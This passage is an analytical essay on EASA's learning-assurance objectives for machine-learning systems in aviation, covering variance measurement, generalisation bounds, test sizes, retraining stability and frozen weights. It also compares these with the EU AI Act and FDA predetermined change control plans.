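For LM-07-SL, EASA advises applicants to choose a model family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high, "in order to ensure reproducibility". A simpler family with more bias is also acceptable if it meets the performance requirements, since simpler models are easier to train and explain and may vary less.

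Whether this reasoning works depends on what "reproducibility" means. If it means that a second run with the same data and seed gives the same weights, the network's complexity doesn't matter, because the result depends on whether the arithmetic is deterministic. Low variance is relevant only if "reproducibility" means that models trained with new seeds or new data behave alike.

Even then, the advice fits classical models better than large networks. Measured variance can fall as a network grows beyond the size at which it fits its training data exactly, so an applicant who shrinks a large network to reduce its variance may increase it instead. EASA adds that regularisation, a standard way of constraining complex models, may be unnecessary when the data far outnumber the parameters. A detector with 100 million parameters would need far more than 100 million training examples to meet that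 condition.

EASA also asks applicants to estimate variance, for instance by *k*-fold sampling, in which they divide the data into *k* parts and train *k* models, leaving out a different part each time. This is much better evidence than a parameter count, but it tends to underestimate the variance. With five parts, any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the models will usually resemble each other more than models trained on separate data would.

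### Variance measured in the wrong place

A more serious weakness of LM-08 is how it treats variance. EASA suggests measuring bias as the mean of the "in sample error" (the error on the training data) and variance as the statistical variance of that error. Textbook variance is instead how much predictions differ between retrained models, and one measure can be high when the other is low.

The *k*-nearest-neighbours method predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the *k* most similar training examples. Suppose those outcomes contain normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the right answer is the same for all the neighbours, so the method has no bias in the statistical sense. When the query is itself a training example, it is its own nearest neighbour. With *k* = 1, the method therefore returns the recorded outcome and makes no error. With *k* = 10, the average squared error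 on the training examples is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on training data (EASA's "bias") | 0 | 0.9 |
| Variance of that squared error across examples (EASA's "variance") | 0 | 1.62 |
| Textbook variance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected squared error on a new case | 2 | 1.1 |

*k* = 1 gives answers that vary ten times as much from one training set to the next, and its error on new cases is nearly twice as large, but it still scores perfectly on EASA's measures. The same would happen with a network big enough to memorise its training images.

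EASA doesn't say whether applicants should take the variance across training examples or across repeated training runs. Taking it across runs doesn't help much, because a hundred networks that all memorise their training data will have zero training error, however much their outputs differ on new images.

Other objectives partly make up for this by requiring applicants to test the trained model on separate data, which would expose a model that had memorised its training data and did badly on new cases. But a good test score for one model is weak evidence of how another training run would have turned out. To show that, an applicant would do better to compare the answers of the resampled models from LM-07-SL on images that none of them was trained on.

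### Bounds that are too loose

LM-04 asks for a promise about data the model has not seen. Let *G* be the gap between the error during development and the error in use. A generalisation bound has the form

Pr(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant is willing to allow and δ is the chance that the promise fails. The probability covers the training sets the developer might have drawn. EASA gives an example of such a bound, based on the VC dimension *d* of the model family and the number *n* of training examples:

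G < √[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

For the bank's cutoff, *d* is 1, and with δ at 1%, about 174,000 applicants are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If the aircraft detector has a VC dimension of 100 million, about one for each weight, the same formula requires roughly 12 trillion labelled examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It hopes for tighter bounds and ran a research project, MLEAP, from 2022 to 2024, partly to look for them.

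In the meantime, applicants can use test data to bound a model's error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 26,500 independent test images are enough to measure the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. The size of the network makes no difference, because the test images played no part in choosing its weights. For the same reason, a developer who adjusts the model after seeing the test results can't simply reuse the images. EASA warns that going back to improve the data or the training may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

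A margin of one point is of little use for rare but serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one aircraft in a million, a tester would need about 3 million test cases with no misses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives because no finite test set covers every possible input. The paper therefore turns to formal verification.

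### Stable training and a stable model

LM-11 comes closest to the experiments on training the same model twice. Applicants should analyse what happens when training examples are replaced or mislabelled, and EASA suggests that they also consider random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. EASA lets applicants choose what to measure, subject to its agreement, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice. If an applicant promised that two runs would differ by at most half a percentage point in accuracy, about 98% of pairs of Jordan's fully trained image networks would pass. Practically none would pass if the promise were a churn of at most 1%, because networks trained from different seeds disagreed on about 5% of images.

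Both comparisons are legitimate. Average accuracy matters to an authority that wants to know whether the procedure reliably yields a good detector. Churn matters more to an operator replacing one approved version with another, because pilots who have learned when to distrust the old detector may find that the new one fails in different situations.

LM-12 calls for tests of the frozen model's stability against disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain, including its edges and corners. To show that the tests leave no gaps, EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each one. Dividing height, pitch and time of day into ten ranges each gives 1,000 boxes. Ten parameters would give 10 billion, and test flights will visit only a tiny fraction of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*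 (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle. The boxes also cannot cover everything, because nobody can codify every background that might appear in an image, as EASA acknowledges.

### Tolerances on the flight computer

EASA allows a model's output on the flight computer to differ from its output on the training computer, within tolerances that the applicant sets. The applicant then checks that converting the model for the flight computer has not damaged the properties established earlier. For example, the applicant may switch to arithmetic with fewer digits if the model's behaviour stays within the tolerance.

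A tolerance on confidences is sensible, but it does not guarantee the same decision. When two categories are nearly tied, a permitted difference of 0.001 can change which one the detector reports. An applicant who needs the category to stay the same has to set the tolerance on the category itself, or have the system treat near-ties as undecided.

Existing hardware guidance covers several kinds of chip but not GPUs, whose parallel parts can interfere with each other in complex ways and whose timing may not be deterministic. EASA says GPUs will need their own guidance. For data preparation, however, it asks that each operation that turns the source data into a training set give exactly the same result when repeated.

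### Learning in use

"At this stage", EASA will not accept a system that can keep learning in operation, and applicants must confirm that their system does not have this ability.

The rest of the guidance makes this almost unavoidable, because every test result and stability measurement applies to one set of weights. A detector that adjusted its weights after each flight would need new evidence each time, and two aircraft that left the factory with identical detectors would soon have different ones.

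On 10 November 2025, EASA moved from guidance towards rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They apply to the same two levels of automation, assisting people and cooperating with them. EASA confirmed in comments for Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal keeps the exclusion. Learning takes place offline, and updates go through a controlled, documented change process. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's role may be. Organisations have to define measurable performance indicators and look for deviations once a system is in service.

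The main change is in legal form. The 2024 guidance helped applicants with individual projects, while the proposal is meant to become a common framework for all of aviation. A second proposal will connect that framework to the rules for particular fields. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is dissatisfied with the new framework. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that an AI label doesn't justify a lower level of control or understanding. EASA also wants systems that their operators can understand, but its learning objectives rely largely on evidence about data, training and tests, which someone can collect without understanding the network's logic.

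None of this is settled. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that an industry standard that applicants are expected to rely on was still a draft on October 2, with publication planned for the end of the year.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean accepting systems that learn in flight, because developers can train a program by trial and error in a simulator and freeze its weights before installing it in an aircraft.

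### The AI Act and the bank

The European Union's AI Act is less strict about learning in use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform "consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. It allows systems to keep learning after they reach the market, but their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs ("feedback loops").

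Article 15 requires the level of performance to be consistent, but not each answer. Its wording doesn't plainly forbid a bank from retraining its scoring model, keeping the same accuracy, and reversing its decision on one applicant in twenty. The requirement about feedback loops is harder to meet than it looks, because a lender usually doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

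The bank has some time to prepare, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. For aircraft, the Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

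### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow a manufacturer to change a medical model without a new application each time. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* when it submits the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

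A company that sells a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The plan would specify the training data, a separate set of test patients, and the results a new version must achieve, such as detecting at least as many cases without more false alarms. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission to the FDA; otherwise, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as using a model authorised only for adults on children, would generally need a new review.

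This differs from learning without supervision, because the FDA approves the limits and the test in advance. Article 43 of the AI Act is similar. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't require a new assessment if the developer specified and documented them at the first one.

Under each approach, the authority assesses an identified version for stated conditions of use, against limits that the developer has to justify. Later versions need either a new assessment or a test agreed beforehand. EASA is strictest about fixing the version, since it requires frozen weights. The FDA is more flexible about later versions, and the AI Act leaves the most to the developer.

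All of these regulators find it difficult to decide how much to retest after a small change. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a corrected line affects only one function and retest only that function. Tests can't be limited this way after retraining, because even a tiny change can alter as many predictions as a new random seed would. A developer who retrains after removing one mislabelled picture therefore has to repeat the tests for the whole domain.
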